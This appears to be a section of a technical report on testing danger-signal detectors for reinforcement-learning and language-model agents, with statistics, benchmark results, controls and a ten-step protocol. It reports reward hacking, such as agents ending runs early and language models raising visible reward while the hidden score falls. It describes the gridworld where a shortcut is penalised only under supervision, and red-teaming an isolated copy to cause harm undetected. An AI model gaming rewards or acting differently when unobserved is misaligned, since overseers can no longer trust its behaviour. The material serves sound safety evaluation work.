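Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10,000 steps, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and raises false alarms on 1% of safe steps. A million steps contain 100 hazards, of which the detector catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 steps. The share of alarms that are right is

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the original's. The original detector may still be worth using if responding to an alarm does little harm compared with the harm it prevents, as in the smoke detector rule. But reporting only "99% hits and 1% false alarms" would give users little idea of how often the alarm would interrupt them.

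A low false-alarm rate per step can still mean a false alarm in most long runs. DreamGuard's published rates are per run, so they aren't directly comparable with rates per step.

Measuring the detector's hit rate in ordinary use would take a long time, because a million steps contain only 100 hazards. A team can instead start several hundred test runs close to a hazard and count how many hazards the detector catches. These runs contain far more danger than ordinary use, so the team also needs ordinary runs to measure how often hazards and false alarms occur.

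A test without failures also doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 1,000 independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So 1,000 clean runs show only that the rate is below about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a rate of 0.3%, a fleet that made 10,000 runs a month would have about 30 failures. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one of the 1,000 runs fails, the limit rises from about 0.3% to about 0.47%.

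Small differences between agents may also be due to chance. Robots A and B fell eight times in total during testing. If they were equally safe, the falls would still be split at least as unevenly as 2 and 6 about 29% of the time.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but 1,000 runs from the same starting point on the same map may only repeat one easy situation. Those runs also test only one trained agent, whereas a claim about a training method requires testing many, as the uneven results in Cart-Pole showed. Even if 20 training runs all produce safe agents, up to 14% of future training runs could still produce unsafe ones.

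### What existing benchmarks measure

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for agents that should respect safety limits while they learn. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty into 18 environments. The robots must reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding marked areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the safety signal, called "cost", is 1 for a step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

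Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements: the final agent's return, whether its cost per run stays within a limit, and the average cost per step over all of training. They acknowledge that the last can hide dangerous periods, because a long safe stretch can offset a bad start. They average their results over all 18 environments and report them as percentages of the result for PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety limit. The two "Lagrangian" methods adjust the penalty's weight automatically.

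| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 78% | 59% | 65% |

PPO-Lagrangian was safer during training and TRPO-Lagrangian was safer afterwards, but the differences were small and each environment had only three training runs. Both methods lost at least two-thirds of the return.

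*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark with more robots, speed limits, camera-only tasks and multi-agent tasks. It compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments, again by reward and by cost against a limit. Researchers often set this limit at an average cost of 25 per run. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets it to zero, on the grounds that no number of catastrophes is acceptable in applications such as robots working near people.

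When the limit is zero, existing methods tend either to break it or to achieve little of the task. The algorithm of Wagner and colleagues requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible at that point, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. It combined high safety with strong task performance on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. But Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator, so they don't aim to prevent violations during training.

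*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that an agent may learn to end its runs early, which keeps its cost per run low. It also proposes measuring the longest streak of unsafe steps, since one long stay in danger may matter more than several brief ones. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, the SAC-Lag algorithm had almost twice the cost per step of TRPO-Lagrangian during training (0.33 against 0.17) but scored better on all three versions of the new measure.

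*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) scores an agent with a function it can't see. In one of its nine small worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A short route crosses a forbidden tile, which loses the agent 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. Without the supervisor, the short route earns 47 visible points and the safe route earns 41. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present, so it gives the short route only 17.

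The hidden score combines usefulness and safety. An agent that stood still in that world for the full 100 steps would score −100, well below one that took the forbidden route. A team testing a fear signal should therefore report harm and task return separately. It should also keep all its training runs. Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs per agent because one algorithm was unstable. If a method produced a dangerous agent in one run out of five, discarding the worst quarter could remove every dangerous agent from the results.

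Two of the benchmark's worlds are directly relevant to fear signals. In island navigation, a robot that isn't waterproof must reach a goal without ever touching water, even while learning. The benchmark gives the agent its distance from the nearest water at each step, so it tests whether the agent uses a danger signal, not whether it can learn one. In lava world, the agent trains on one map and is then tested on another where the bridge over the lava has moved by one cell.

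Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these worlds to text and tested four language models without explaining the goals or dangers. All four scored close to the maximum in island navigation. In lava world, where the maximum is about 40, their average scores ranged from −6.5 to −54.7. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but sometimes misjudged its own position and walked into it. The models had not trained on the original map, so the failures probably came from misreading the new one rather than following an old route.

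*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the worlds to test whether agents can discover hazards for themselves. The agents' instructions give the layout and the effects of each action, but never mention safety. For example, they describe a flask of whisky, which makes most later actions random, only as an "item" worth 5 points.

Newer benchmarks for language-model agents include ASSE-Security, from 2025, and SafetyDrift, from 2026. Most such benchmarks label a whole run as safe or unsafe, which is enough to count hits but not to measure lead time. So Lin and colleagues had to identify the first hazardous step themselves. They used rules and a language model to produce the initial labels, and two people checked them. Safety Gym and the gridworlds don't score alarms or takeovers, so a team would have to add those measurements.

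### Controls that isolate the signal

The basic control is an otherwise identical agent without the fear signal, as in the experiments of Lipton and colleagues. It needs the same network, amount of training and starting conditions. If the agent with the signal also learned from recorded accidents or from an expert, the control should have access to them too. Otherwise, the extra information could explain any improvement.

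A penalty can change an agent's behaviour even if it carries no information about danger. Suppose the fear penalty subtracts 10 points on 5% of steps. A second control agent loses 10 points on a random 5% of steps, regardless of where it is. It loses an average of half a point per step, so this control shows any effect of lower rewards alone, including an incentive to end runs early. A stricter version gives every place a fixed random danger score, so the agent can learn to avoid certain places, but those places are unrelated to the real danger. If this agent has as few accidents as the agent with the real signal, the benefit probably came from moving around less.

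For an alarm that triggers takeovers, the equivalent control has the same number of takeovers at random times. A robot that stops 20 times per run may fall less often simply because it spends less time moving.

For steering, the control is a vector of the same size in a random direction, but one such vector isn't enough. Zhou calculated the chance of a result at least as large as the one for fear as

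(1 + number of random directions with an equal or larger effect) ÷ (1 + number of random directions)

In an additional test, none of five random directions at twice the main strength matched fear's effect on the building ratings. But with only five directions, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%. Getting it below 5% takes at least 20 directions. Even a clear difference from random directions doesn't show that the effect is specific to fear, so a team should also test other emotions. Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain with fear and sadness for this reason.

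Another control, which Zhou used on the damaged buildings, is to lower the alarm threshold of the agent without the signal until it raises as many alarms as the agent with it. If both agents then catch the same number of hazards, lowering the threshold works as well as adding the signal.

In Zhou's results, the unsteered model also detected damage better when it received correct descriptions of the damage instead of its own, and its d′ rose from 1.52 to 2.42. Its threshold stayed strict (c = 0.91), so it still missed 38% of the unsafe buildings. A team could use a similar test to confirm that its measurements can detect a real improvement.

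### Tests for gaming and excessive fear

A detector that works on familiar hazards may miss new ones. Safety Gym rearranges the objects before every run, but the same kinds of hazard appear in training and testing unless the researchers separate them. A team could train a robot with pillars and vases and save the moving objects, called gremlins, for the test. The team should also test how the robot handles failing equipment. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simulations that can repeat the same disturbance to a robot's controls, sensor readings or physical properties, so each version of an agent can face identical faults.

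Excessive fear shows up in safe situations that resemble feared ones, such as a painted line that looks like a ledge. The best test cases are pairs that differ only in whether harm can follow. For example, Tagliabue and colleagues used sentences about painless injuries as a control. These scored higher on the pain direction than every other control, so the direction still responds somewhat to injury itself. With a robot, the team should record where it goes as well as how often the alarm sounds, because avoidance can continue after the alarm stops.

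The team also needs a measure of harm that affects neither training nor the choice of which agent to test. In a simulator, this can be a direct record of collisions or deleted files, kept where the agent can't read or change it. Designers can also train a copy of the agent, in isolation, to cause harm without triggering the alarm. This can reveal harms the alarm misses that ordinary test runs might take years to find.

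Good scores also need an explanation. In one of the gridworlds, an agent has to accept that a certain tile may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41, close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. The model probably would not have behaved so well if it had understood the tile differently.

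A bad score can also come from unclear instructions rather than gaming. In a boat race where agents can collect points without completing laps, a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, had a hidden score of −9.1. Telling it to complete laps raised the score to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking model achieved without being told, so unclear instructions explained only part of the problem.

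Finally, the team should repeat the tests after further training. The plain DQNs in Adventure Seeker could have passed a single early test, but they later forgot the danger. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

### A test protocol

The following procedure suits an agent that can make thousands of runs in a simulator or an isolated copy of its working environment.

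1. Before training, define what counts as a catastrophe and set a value for the harm from catastrophes, false alarms and takeovers. Choose one main measurement and the highest acceptable failure rate. Zhou made 24 comparisons of one overall score, and only one difference held up after correction for the number of comparisons.
2. Divide the maps or tasks into three groups, for training, for setting thresholds and for the final test. Keep at least one kind of hazard out of the first two groups.
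3. Train the agent with the signal, the same agent without it, and one with random penalties or takeovers. Use 20 training runs for each version if possible, and keep them all.
4. At every step, record the danger score, any alarm, the action the agent proposed, the action it carried out, the reward and the independent measure of harm. Count catastrophes from the first step of training.
5. Stop the learning and set the thresholds on the second group. Include a version of the agent without the signal whose threshold produces the same number of alarms.
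6. Run every version from the same starting points in the third group. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, plan for at least 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Add separate runs that begin near hazards to measure misses and lead time.
7. At a random sample of alarms, copy the state and continue both with and without the takeover. Use the results to estimate false alarms, prevented harm and the harm that takeovers cause.
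8. Test the new hazards, safe lookalikes and equipment faults. Then switch off the signal in the simulator to find out whether the agent has learned to avoid danger or still depends on the alarm.
9. Train the agent for as long again and repeat steps 5 to 8 with new test cases. Read a sample of successful runs as well as every failure.
10. Publish all eight measurements for each version, with the spread across training runs and the worst run. Include the settings, the test cases and the code, so that another team can repeat the test.

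For a physical robot, the team should follow tests in simulation with slow, supervised runs. These runs will be too few to establish a low failure rate, but they can reveal hazards and false alarms that did not appear in simulation.
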